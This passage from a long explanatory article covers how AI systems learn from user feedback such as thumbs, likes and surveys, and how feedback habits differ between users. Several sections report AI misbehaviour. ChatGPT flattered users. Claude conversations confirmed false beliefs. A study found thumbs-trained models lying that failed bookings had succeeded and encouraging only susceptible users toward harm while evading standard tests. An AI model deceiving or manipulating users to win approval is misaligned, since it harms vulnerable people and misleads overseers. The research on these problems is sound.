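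The flattery arose mostly because approval is a poor measure of an answer's quality, whichever user gives it. A user can sincerely press thumbs-up on praise for a bad business plan, and the thumbs-up accurately records that they liked the answer. Knowing more about how that user gives feedback would help only if the company had other evidence of whether the plan succeeded.

The flattery could hurt some users more than others. Excessive praise for a poem may only be annoying, while agreement with a delusion can be dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. An average across all users gives little weight to a small group at serious risk.

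In its first post, OpenAI also pointed out that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities. That addresses differences in taste, but it doesn't solve the problem of chatbots seeking approval, because someone who wants constant agreement might choose the most agreeable personality. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction comes closer to solving that problem, although OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it would measure this satisfaction.

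### Approval of conversations that mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers and two outside colleagues looked for this problem in more than 500,000 Claude interactions with thumbs ratings from late 2024 to late 2025. They used another Claude model to identify conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their values.

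For example, Claude might agree that a user's relatives are spying on them, declare that a partner is toxic, or write all of a user's romantic messages for them to copy. Such conversations are uncommon. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs.

The researchers then compared the share of thumbs that were positive on these conversations with the share for all rated conversations. They did the same for conversations with signs that the harm had occurred.

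| What the conversation could distort | Thumbs-up when harm was possible | Thumbs-up when there were signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

People who had come to believe something false were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up. That makes sense, because they still thought it was true. In the random sample, these users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Others had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

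How the researchers identified harm may exaggerate this contrast. They could recognise a distorted action mainly when the user expressed regret, and someone who has just done so is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users whose distorted beliefs they could recognise had embraced those beliefs, often with gratitude. The last column leaves out people who regretted an action but never told Claude.

The thumbs also applied to whole conversations, so it isn't clear which answer people liked, and there is no record of how the same people would have rated a more careful response. So the higher ratings are evidence that these conversations didn't put users off, but weaker evidence that users preferred them to an available alternative.

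Differences between users could produce the same pattern. Suppose people who treat Claude as an authority give a thumbs-up in 90% of their ratings, whatever the answer, while everyone else does so in 70%. If the first group has more of the risky conversations, those conversations will have above-average ratings even though nobody prefers them. The researchers found similar results across subjects, so the mix of topics probably doesn't explain the pattern. But they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Comparing each person's ratings of risky and ordinary conversations would show how much of the gap comes from generous raters.

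Chatbots' continued approval of false beliefs is harder to attribute to users' feedback habits. A user who gives a thumbs-up only rarely, when sincerely pleased, could still reward a chatbot for confirming a delusion. Treating that rare thumbs-up as strong evidence of satisfaction would make the error worse.

The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. The group giving feedback may have changed to include more vulnerable people, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer basic mistakes, leaving fewer complaints about them in the data. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations. A reward model trained on the whole year's thumbs would treat all the ratings alike, whichever explanation is right.

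### What the trained reward models favoured

High ratings do harm only if they influence the chatbot's training. To see whether they might, *Who's in Charge?* tested a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The study used 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the reward model scored highest.

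Choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest from a larger set of candidates made little difference to how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model did not strongly favour such answers, as the thumbs alone might have done, but it didn't discourage them either. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent, so a small effect in either direction could have been missed.

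The researchers wrote in January 2026 that human feedback is still central to training chatbots, although developers now also use artificial data based on written principles. They did not describe users' thumbs ratings of Claude as part of its training, and they warned about the incentives that using those ratings could create. In Meta's account of its AI characters, also from 2026, thumbs have only a limited role. Neither account describes training on regenerations.

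### Treating susceptible users differently

In the examples so far, the chatbot changed its behaviour towards everybody. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on thumbs could instead teach a model to treat certain people badly. The experiments used small models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and users simulated by other language models.

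In each training cycle, the model talked to the simulated users, they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model to produce more of what had earned approval. Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of the situations the researchers tested. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles when every user's feedback rewarded it.

In one situation, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Anyone who can't see the error may approve of the lie, so this problem again doesn't depend on differences between users.

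Another situation resembled therapy, with users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible, meaning that they gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged them to give in. The rest preferred sound advice. Short background descriptions portrayed susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible but contained some other clue about who was susceptible.

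A calculation with made-up rates shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose 70% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible users give a thumbs-up to sound advice, while 5% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users give one to encouragement.

| What the model does | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 70% | 20% | 69.0% |
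| Encourages everyone | 5% | 90% | 6.7% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

If the model had to treat all users alike, sound advice would easily earn more approval than encouragement. Once it can recognise susceptible users, encouraging them earns more approval, and training rewards the model each time it does so. But the overall share of thumbs-up rises by only 1.4 percentage points, which a company would probably welcome as a small improvement.

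Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with a group of users in which 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests contained few of the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

This result depends on differences between users. The training treated every thumbs-up as equally good evidence of a good response, even though a thumbs-up from a susceptible user was evidence of harmful advice. Giving those users' thumbs less weight, or reversing their meaning, would remove the incentive to give harmful advice, but only if the developer could identify those users.

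Two other remedies worked less well. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some situations. In the booking example, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by questioning a trip to New York in bad weather.

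Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent most real users. They argue that it plausibly represents a minority, and that a minority is enough to produce the effect. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that it has done so in any real product. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that its chatbot learned to single out people who were easy to please.

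Paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot with memory can retain those details for later conversations. Williams and colleagues expect training a separate model for each user to make the problem worse. A company that collects information about users to interpret their thumbs ratings more accurately would therefore need to keep its chatbot from using the same information to exploit them.

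## Can a system learn from logs what an action means to each user?

Suppose a news app shows someone articles at random, and they press the heart on 30% of them, nearly all about miracle diets. They may use the heart for articles they enjoy, or they may distrust these articles and use it to mark claims they want to check. Both explanations fit the log equally well, and would still do so after ten thousand more articles.

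Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) describe this sign ambiguity in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*. If a pattern of satisfaction could have produced a log, the opposite pattern, with satisfied and dissatisfied swapped throughout, would have produced the same log. As with search results that never change rank, the log alone isn't enough to tell which pattern is right, so a system needs an outside assumption to choose between them.

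### Three assumptions about how people signal

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) introduced a framework for such problems in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*. Their opening example is a prosthetic arm that learns, without being told, which of its wearer's signals mean it moved correctly. Similarly, a recommender sees a user, chooses an item and receives some feedback. It has to learn to choose satisfying items without observing whether any item satisfied the user.

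The 2021 method searches for two things at once: a way of choosing items and a way of reading the feedback. It looks for the pair with the largest gap between how satisfied users seem with the chosen items and how satisfied they seem with random ones. The gap equals

(true satisfaction with chosen items − true satisfaction with random items) × quality of the reading,

where the quality is 1 for a perfect reading and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. Two negatives make a positive, so a system that reads everything backwards and chooses the worst items also gets a positive gap.

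The tie breaks if random items are usually bad. Suppose one item in ten satisfies each user. With the right reading and the right choices, the system infers 100% satisfaction with the items it chose and 10% with random ones, a gap of 0.9. With both the reading and the choices reversed, it infers 100% and 90%, a gap of only 0.1, so it can identify the right reading by the larger gap. If there were two items and one satisfied the user, both gaps would be 0.5 and the system couldn't tell which reading was right.

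This argument also requires the feedback to depend on satisfaction alone. Later papers relaxed that requirement in different directions.

| Work | What feedback can depend on | What this means in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | Satisfaction | Everyone signals alike, whatever the item |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | Satisfaction and the item | People save recipes they enjoy and share jokes they enjoy, but all do so alike |
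| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022 | Satisfaction and the user | One person hearts what they enjoy and another what they doubt, but each does so for every item |

The second version came from work on brain scans. If a computer guesses the number someone is thinking of and displays it, the scan records the person's response both to the number itself and to whether the guess was right. The system therefore learns to interpret the feedback separately for each displayed number. Each interpretation could still be reversed, mistaking right guesses for wrong ones and vice versa, so the developers must also know a way of choosing numbers that makes each one right either clearly less or clearly more than half the time.

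Maghakian and colleagues considered both assumptions unnatural for recommenders because users differ. They cited research in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. These differences in how often people act could come from taste, so they are only indirect evidence that the actions mean different things to different users.

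### Guessing which item the user saw

If every user may signal differently, a system can't learn to read one person's heart by comparing it with other people's. Maghakian and colleagues instead train a model to work backwards, guessing from the user and the feedback which item the user had just seen. The method has five steps:

1. The system shows user x an item a, which it picks with a known probability P(a | x), and records the feedback y.
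2. A model learns to estimate P(a | x, y), the probability that the user saw item a, given the feedback.
3. By assumption, the item affects the feedback only through the user's reaction r. Feedback can therefore help to identify the item only by revealing the reaction: P(a | x, y) = Σ P(r | x, y) × P(a | x, r), where the sum runs over the possible reactions.
4. Suppose the feedback shows that the reaction was neutral. By Bayes' rule, the probability is then P(neutral | x, a) × P(a | x) / P(neutral | x). The first factor is at most 1. If more than half of the items would leave this user neutral, the denominator is more than ½, so the whole expression is less than 2 × P(a | x).
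5. If the model gives the item a probability of more than twice its prior, P(a | x), the reaction can't have been neutral.

Suppose the system picks at random from ten items, so each has a prior of 10%. One user saves the one item she loves and presses like on the other nine out of habit. After a save, the model gives the item she loves a probability of 100%, far above the 20% threshold. After a like, it gives each of the other nine a probability of 11%, which is below the threshold, so the system treats the like as neutral. The system learns to count her saves but not her likes without being told what either button is for.

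The rule works only if strong reactions are rare. Suppose another user loves eight of the ten items and presses like on those, but does nothing after the other two. Given a like, each of the eight has a probability of 12.5%, which is below the threshold. Given no feedback, each of the other two has a probability of 50%. The system would therefore classify his likes as neutral and his silence as the strong reaction.

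A good feed shows people many things they enjoy, so strong reactions may not be rare in its logs. The researchers correct for this by weighting the logs as if the feed had chosen items at random. If the feed shows an item five times as often as random choice would, that item counts for a fifth as much. But weighting can't make up for items the feed never showed.

The derivation also assumes that each kind of feedback, including none, comes from only one kind of reaction. The generous user in the earlier hypothetical app doesn't fit this assumption, because she presses the heart for 60% of satisfying items and 30% of the rest. If one item in ten satisfies her, a heart raises that item's probability of being satisfying only to 18%, so the system would ignore her hearts. The sparing user presses the heart for 5% of satisfying items and 0.5% of the rest, so a heart raises the probability to 53%,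 which is enough. The user who saves things to check saves 20% of satisfying items and 40% of the rest. Neither saving an item nor leaving it unsaved raises the probability above 13%, so the system would learn nothing about the habit it was meant to discover. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback doesn't meet the assumption, since people sometimes tap by accident, and leave the problem to future work.

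### Telling delight from dislike

A neutral reaction also differs from a bad one. People ignore most of what a feed shows them, so active dislike may be as rare as delight, and a dislike identifies an item as well as a save does. A system that has only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, will treat both dislike and delight as satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues noticed this when their two-state system sometimes optimised for obviously negative feedback from real users.

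They therefore added a third state, so that a user can be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. To tell the two strong reactions apart, the system needs one signal that satisfied users never give and dissatisfied users sometimes do, such as a dislike button. Each reaction then gets a score:

- 0 if the item's probability is no more than twice its prior
- −1/α if the probability is higher and the user gave the negative signal
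- 1 if the probability is higher and they didn't

Here α is the share of dissatisfied reactions that include the negative signal. Suppose dissatisfied users press dislike one time in five and otherwise skip. Each dislike then scores −5 and each skip scores 1. Five bad recommendations get one dislike and four skips, for a total of −1, while five good ones total 5. The system therefore learns to avoid bad items even though people mostly skip them. The developer has to estimate α, and too high an estimate would let the skips outweigh the dislikes.

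In a simulation with these proportions, the three-state system quickly learned to satisfy users, while the two-state system swung between pleasing and annoying them. When the researchers made dislikes rarer, the three-state system needed more data but still succeeded.

The method thus still assumes that everybody uses one of the buttons in the same way, though not all of them. Even a dislike button may not meet that assumption, since one of Cen and colleagues' participants pressed it on things they enjoyed.

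Ordinary language is another source of shared meaning. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) had a language model classify people's replies as positive or negative feedback, with instructions to treat words like "no" and "undo" as signs of a complaint. This distinguishes positive from negative feedback without a special button, but it interprets the same words the same way for every user.

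### Simulated users and a real image service

A simulation with 100 users and 100 words most clearly demonstrates that the method can learn opposite habits. The system guessed the type of forest on a piece of land, and a simulated user replied to each guess with one word. Half of the users replied to right answers with words from one list and to wrong answers with words from another. The other half did the reverse. The system received the identity of the user with each reply, but no information about what any word meant or which convention each user followed. It cleanly separated the users into two groups, and did the same with the words.

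The simulated users were far more cooperative than real ones. They replied every time, never chose from the wrong list and never changed convention.

A second simulation used 2016 posts from the Facebook pages of ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times*. It treated each outlet's readership as one user, so the system learned one habit per readership rather than per person. The system used the angry reaction as its negative signal. Maghakian and colleagues compared it with two systems modelled on Facebook's rankings, one rewarding emoji reactions and the other comments.

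The emoji system ended up choosing posts that displeased readers of CBS and CNN, because those readers used many of the emojis to express displeasure. The comment system worked well for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox and the *Times*. Only the three-state system consistently chose posts that all five groups enjoyed.

This supports the idea that a fixed formula can serve some groups much worse than others. It is weaker evidence about actual readers, because nobody asked them what they enjoyed. The researchers estimated whether each group's experience was good, neutral or bad partly from the reactions the posts had received, then generated the simulated feedback from those estimates. The results therefore could not show readers who were angry about a scandal and wanted more reporting on it.

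The third test used millions of interactions from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The table compares the new systems with the service's existing one, which used a reward formula that engineers wrote by hand. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | +6.7% (−0.1% to +15.2%) | +2.9% (−1.5% to +5.4%) | +7.2% (−24.9% to +27.4%) |
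| Two states | +0.5% (−7.4% to +9.1%) | −5.1% (−8.6% to −1.2%) | +33.7% (+14.1% to +55.7%) |

The two-state system raised dislikes by about a third, and the third state was meant to solve that problem. Maghakian and colleagues write that the method outperformed the hand-built formula, but every interval for the three-state system includes zero, so the results show only that it did about as well. That would still be useful to a company, since engineers usually arrive at such formulas by laborious trial and error.

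In a separate comparison, a system trained only on clicks received 31% more dislikes than the reference, while the three-state system received 8% fewer. The three-state system also got slightly more clicks.

These production results are totals of clicks, likes and dislikes across all users, so they treat each action as meaning the same thing for everyone, which is the assumption the method was designed to replace. If some users press like to mark images they object to, a system that understood them would show them fewer such images and receive fewer likes, which would look like a worse result. The researchers had no direct measure of satisfaction, and they don't report whether the system learned different meanings for different people. The experiment shows that the method can run on a large service without worsening the usual measures, but it can't show that the service understood its users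 better.

### Guarantees and longer conversations

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* gave the first mathematical guarantee for the personalised version in 2024. It showed that regret, the total satisfaction a system loses by not always choosing the best item for each user, grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the limit is 100 points after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the limit on average loss per round falls from 0.1 points to 0.01. The limit is higher when there are more items to choose from.

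The proof makes assumptions much like the earlier ones. It assumes that each user's feedback reveals their reaction exactly and that there are only two possible reactions. It also assumes that, on average, fewer than half of the items satisfy a given user, and that at least one is good enough to stand out. The system must also start with a period of random recommendations, so the guarantee doesn't cover a company that has only existing logs from its feed.

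The researchers also found a weakness in the threshold rule. If the threshold is 40%, estimates of 39.9% and 40.1% lead to opposite conclusions, although the difference may be due to chance. The researchers replaced the jump with a gradual increase. In an experiment with five possible answers, estimates below 30% counted as 0, those above 40% as 1, and an estimate of 35% as one half.

They tested this by having a system identify handwritten digits. Its only feedback was a picture of another digit, one higher than the true digit if the answer was right and one lower if it was wrong. A picture of a 4 therefore meant "right" after a 3 and "wrong" after a 5. The system reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the sudden threshold. That 0.9-point improvement is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about four points. Both versions show that a system can learn what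 a signal means even when the meaning reverses with the context.

Another test used replies to chatbot answers, but a language model wrote all the replies, so the test didn't include real people with different habits.

In February 2026 the same team extended the method to systems that make a series of choices and receive feedback only at the end (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*). This could help with clarifying questions, which Meta's thumbs-trained models undervalued, because the method can credit a question with the user's later satisfaction.

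The guarantee is weaker than in the single-step case, with regret of about T^(3/4). To halve the average loss per round, a system needs about 16 times as many rounds, rather than eight times as many. It uses the extra rounds to learn how to reach each possible final situation often enough to interpret feedback there.

A system can't learn what feedback means in some situations, such as when a conversation has gone so badly that every possible reply is equally poor, because the feedback doesn't help identify which reply the system gave. The developer then has to supply a value, such as zero for a chatbot stuck on "I don't know".

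Zhang and colleagues tested the method in an artificial task where the feedback was truthful in 70% of episodes and reversed in the rest. The system could see which kind of episode it was in but wasn't told which kind had truthful feedback. Its average reward was close to 0.7, out of a possible 0.729. In a second test, it learned to ask a clarifying question and then make a restaurant or cinema booking, and it scored 0.95 out of 1. The test used about 3,700 real booking dialogues, and a language model generated the wrong choices.

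### What a trainer's silence means

A related line of research began by studying how people train virtual animals. Someone who rewards good behaviour and ignores the rest uses silence as criticism, while someone who only punishes mistakes uses it as approval. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents a system that works out which kind of trainer it has.

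Their model gives each trainer one probability of staying silent after an action they consider correct and another for an action they consider wrong. It also allows for trainers' mistakes. Suppose trainers misjudge 10% of actions, and half of all actions are correct. The rates below are made up, but the formulas come from the model.

| Trainer | Silent after a correct action | Silent after a wrong action | Chance that an action was correct, after silence |
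|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| Rewards and punishes | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly punishes | 82% | 18% | 82% |

The system learns what a trainer's silence means from situations where earlier rewards and punishments have shown which action is right. If the trainer tends to be silent after right actions in those situations, silence probably means approval in others too. Loftin's method assumes that the reward and punishment buttons have the same known meaning for every trainer, so it has to learn only the meaning of silence. That makes the problem much easier than in interaction-grounded learning, where the meaning of every signal is in doubt.

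Volunteers used the system to teach an animated dog to chase rats from a field. In 227 training sessions, 125 trainers mostly rewarded the dog, six mostly punished it, 93 did both and three rarely responded. But the researchers had recruited many of the volunteers from dog-training groups, which often recommend rewards over punishment. Among paid online workers who trained the same dog, about 85% both rewarded and punished it.

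*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, reports that the dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions when the system inferred the trainer's strategy and in 23% when it ignored silence. Only 26 people finished training a dog, and all of the participants came from dog-training forums. They favoured rewards, which made their silences unusually informative. Still, this is better evidence than the image service provides, because the researchers knew the right answers and could check whether the system had learned them.

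Trainers were watching the dog, but someone scrolling through a feed may never have looked at a post they didn't press "like" on. The method would also learn little from the absence of feedback where feedback is as rare as Meta's hearts.

### Personal tastes and personal habits

Developers have also begun to build reward models that adapt to each user's tastes instead of averaging across users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) presents one that uses some of each user's past choices to predict how that user would score a new answer.

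Models that learn what each user likes usually assume that everyone expresses it in the same way. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises each user's past choices as a set of numbers that changes how the model scores answers, but it uses the same rule, the Bradley-Terry formula, to turn scores into choices for everyone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise gives each type of person their own scores but uses one choice rule for all of them. If someone picks the worse answer to flag it for correction, such a model will treat it as the answer they prefer.

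To allow for different habits, a developer could add a number h for each user:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h × (s(a) − s(b)))),

where s is the user's own score for an answer. A positive h means that they tend to choose what they prefer, and a negative h means the opposite. But the sign ambiguity returns. If h is 1 and the user values a at 2 points more than b, they will choose a 88% of the time. If h is −1 and they value a at 2 points less, they will also choose it 88% of the time. Their choices can't distinguish the two.

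Some researchers avoid this by modelling each person's feedback habits separately while assuming that everyone has the same taste. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust value, which can be negative, but assumes that all of them judge by the same underlying scores. The system can then detect an expert who keeps contradicting the others and reverse that person's labels. It could still get every score and every trust value backwards, so the method relies on a reliable majority to start the training in the right direction.

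That assumption is reasonable when experts judge whether a robot has completed a task, but much less so for music or jokes, where someone who always disagrees with the majority may simply have different tastes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also allows for people who tend to pick the worse answer and assumes each response has one true score.

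Shirali and colleagues also proved that anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal average satisfaction, so a system needs to know who gave each label. It can then separate one person's choices from another's, but it still can't tell from identity alone whether a choice was praise or criticism.

Adding a different kind of label can remove some of these ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both an answer's average score and how much its score varies. Adding two labels that each record whether the answer clears a fixed standard makes it possible to determine both. The developer sets the meaning of these labels in advance, as with the dislike button in the three-state system.

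### Changing habits and scarce feedback

The personalised method requires each user to express satisfaction in the same way for all content. Suppose someone likes every post by her cousin, whether or not she enjoys it, and nothing else. If one post in ten is her cousin's, a like identifies those posts with certainty, and the system classifies them as posts that delighted her. It can't distinguish loyalty from enjoyment because it assumes that her likes don't depend on who posted the item.

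Maghakian and colleagues recognise that feedback can depend on the content as well as the user. They consider the problem intractable if every combination of user and content can have its own meaning, but think a restricted version might be solvable. A partial remedy is to treat the same person in different situations as different users, so that a listener's skips in the car don't affect how the system interprets her skips at work. This helps only if the system can recognise the situation, and it leaves less data for each situation.

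Habits may also change because the system improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that people's feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. A trainer may praise a clumsy first attempt, then criticise the same behaviour once the learner can do better, or gradually stop praising what it already does well. Similarly, someone who liked the first few good recommendations from a new app may stop pressing like even when later ones are just as good. A system that assumes a fixed habit will treat the missing likes as a sign of disappointment.

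Most users also give too little feedback for a system to learn each user's habits. Suppose a chatbot company knew which answers had satisfied a user and only had to find out whether she used hearts to show praise or doubt. If she were twice as likely to press the heart on satisfying answers as on unsatisfying ones, or the reverse, the company would need about 14 hearts on average to be 97% sure which was true. At Meta's average rate of one heart per thousand responses, that would take around 14,000 responses. In practice the company wouldn't know which answers had satisfied her, so it would need more.

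A system can reduce this burden by learning from groups of users who seem to use signals in similar ways, as in the simulation with 100 users. But each of those users replied to every guess, so the system had plenty of evidence about which group they belonged to. It would have almost no evidence for grouping a user who has pressed one heart in a year.

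## What helps when logs are not enough?

A log of hearts can't show whether someone presses the heart on articles they enjoy or on articles they doubt, but the app can ask them. If it sometimes asks people whether an item satisfied them, it can count how often they press the heart on items they say satisfied them and on items they say didn't, which gives both probabilities in a feedback habit. Few people answer, so the app has to apply what it learns from them to everybody else.

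### Working backwards from likes

In the earlier example with generous and sparing users, item Y received more likes than item X, although X satisfied more people. A survey can correct this. If s is the share of a group that an item satisfied, the group's like rate is

like rate = s × P(like | satisfied) + (1 − s) × P(like | not satisfied).

The log supplies the like rate and the survey supplies the two probabilities, so the app can solve for s:

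s = (like rate − P(like | not satisfied)) / (P(like | satisfied) − P(like | not satisfied)).

| Item and group | Like rate | Calculation | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, sparing users | 4.55% | (4.55 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5) | 90% |
| X, generous users | 39% | (39 − 30) / (60 − 30) | 30% |
| Y, sparing users | 1.4% | (1.4 − 0.5) / (5 − 0.5) | 20% |
| Y, generous users | 48% | (48 − 30) / (60 − 30) | 60% |

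The groups are equal in size, so X satisfied 60% of all users and Y satisfied 40%. The app can now rank X first, even if the survey included no questions about either item.

The formula also works for groups that press the heart more often on items that don't satisfy them. Suppose a group presses it on 20% of satisfying items and 40% of the rest, because its members save what they want to check. If they press it on 25% of their views of some item, the share satisfied is (25 − 40) / (20 − 40), or 75%. Survey answers make it possible to tell whether a group's presses are evidence for or against satisfaction, which logs alone leave unclear.

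The app has to calculate this separately for groups with different habits. If it combined this group with an equally large group that has the opposite habit, both probabilities would be 30%, and the formula would divide by zero. The app couldn't tell the two groups apart from heart counts alone.

### When the two rates are close

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula divides any error in the like rate by the gap between the two probabilities, so a small gap makes the estimate unreliable.

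Suppose 1,000 people in each group see item X. Chance will typically shift the like rate by about 1.5 percentage points for generous users and 0.7 for sparing users. Satisfied users are more likely to leave a like than unsatisfied ones, by 30 points in the generous group and 4.5 in the sparing group. Dividing the errors by these gaps gives errors of about 5 and 15 points in the estimated share of satisfied users. So although a single like from a sparing user is better evidence of satisfaction, the sparing group's like rate is a less precise guide to how many people the item satisfied. If a group's satisfied users left a like 30% of the time and its unsatisfied users 28%, an error of 1.5 points in the like rate would become an error of about 75 points in the share satisfied.

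The two probabilities are themselves estimates. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) divides the uncertainty into three parts, one for each probability and one for the main measurement, and notes that enlarging the studies used to estimate the probabilities can sometimes help more than enlarging the main study. Likewise, an app with billions of likes and a few thousand survey answers can gain more from collecting more survey answers than from collecting more likes.

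Some people never press the heart, so the formula has no presses from them to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure with an AI judge that checked other AI agents' conversations for defects. In one batch the judge reported no defects, and the researchers could not recover the true number by any reweighting.

The formula also assumes that a group's habit is the same for every item. If generous users like all of their friends' posts, whether or not they enjoy them, rates from a survey about news articles will be wrong for friends' holiday photos. The app could estimate separate rates for each kind of post, but it would need more survey answers.

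### Who answers?

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows at the bottom of the screen: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after seven seconds or half of the video. Answers are scarce. Because the question interrupts people, Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views, and users respond less than 2% of the time.

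That is at most one answer per 10,000 views. To learn how often dissatisfied sparing users press like, a company might want 1,000 answers from them, only about five of which would come with a like. Collecting those answers would take at least ten million views. A large platform can get that many views from a group of users, but one person watching 200 videos a day would need more than a century.

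Kuaishou instead trains its ranking model on the answers directly, in a separate part of the model so that the far more plentiful clicks and viewing times don't outweigh them. The team reports that this consistently improved satisfaction measures in A/B tests. To check that the answers were meaningful, the team compared them with behaviour. People who said they were dissatisfied with a video interacted with it less than with the average video, and satisfied people interacted more. This suggests that most answers aren't random taps, but it can't show that they are more accurate than behaviour, because the check uses behaviour as its standard.

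In a TikTok study, *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that some users were much more willing to answer surveys than others, and that the number of surveys a person had answered before was one of the best predictors of whether they would respond. They trained a model to predict each user's probability of answering, and weighted each answer by 1 divided by that probability.

For example, suppose an app surveys equal numbers of eager users, who answer 10% of the time, and reluctant users, who answer 1% of the time. If 80% of the eager users and 50% of the reluctant ones are satisfied, 77% of the answers will come from satisfied users. Counting each eager user's answer 10 times and each reluctant user's answer 100 times gives the correct figure, 65%.

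Weighting works only if the model can predict who stays silent. If the model has the same data on two people, but the unhappy one closes the app without answering, the weights can't make up for the missing complaint. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found signs of such silence in a customer chat service, where a model trained on chat logs estimated that people who gave no rating had probably had worse experiences.

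People who answer surveys may also press like more readily than others. Suppose a survey finds that generous users like 60% of satisfying items and 30% of the rest, but users who ignore surveys like only half as many of each. If an item satisfied 75% of those users, about 26% of them would like it, and the formula, with the survey's rates, would estimate that −12.5% were satisfied. That result is clearly impossible, but a smaller difference between the groups could produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

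Yu and colleagues added the survey model's predictions to TikTok's ranking formula. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The survey figure is the best evidence, because reports and dislikes could also fall if people became less inclined to press those buttons.

Survey answers can be unreliable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found one annotator who had rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. A survey shown right after an answer measures only how the person feels at that moment, so someone whose chatbot has just praised a bad business plan would probably choose "satisfied".

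### Does the question work alike for everyone?

A survey can correct for different liking habits only if people use the word "satisfied" in a similar way. Psychologists test for this kind of problem, which they call differential item functioning. It occurs when people from two groups answer a question differently even though they have the same level of whatever the question measures.

A well-known case is a depression questionnaire that asks how often in the past week the person had crying spells. In *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (2013) combined five samples with more than 4,600 people in total. Among people with high scores, women reported more frequent crying spells than men with the same total score. The question therefore inflated women's scores, probably because of norms about who may cry.

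A company could apply the same idea to a like button by comparing people from two groups who gave the same survey answer. If satisfied people in one group press like far more often than satisfied people in the other, the two groups use the button differently.

The choice of test matters. *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* describes the Mantel-Haenszel test for exam questions. The test divides people into bands by total score, compares two groups' odds of a correct answer within each band, and combines the results into one odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The next table applies the test to two groups of equal size that use a heart in opposite ways, assuming equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied people.

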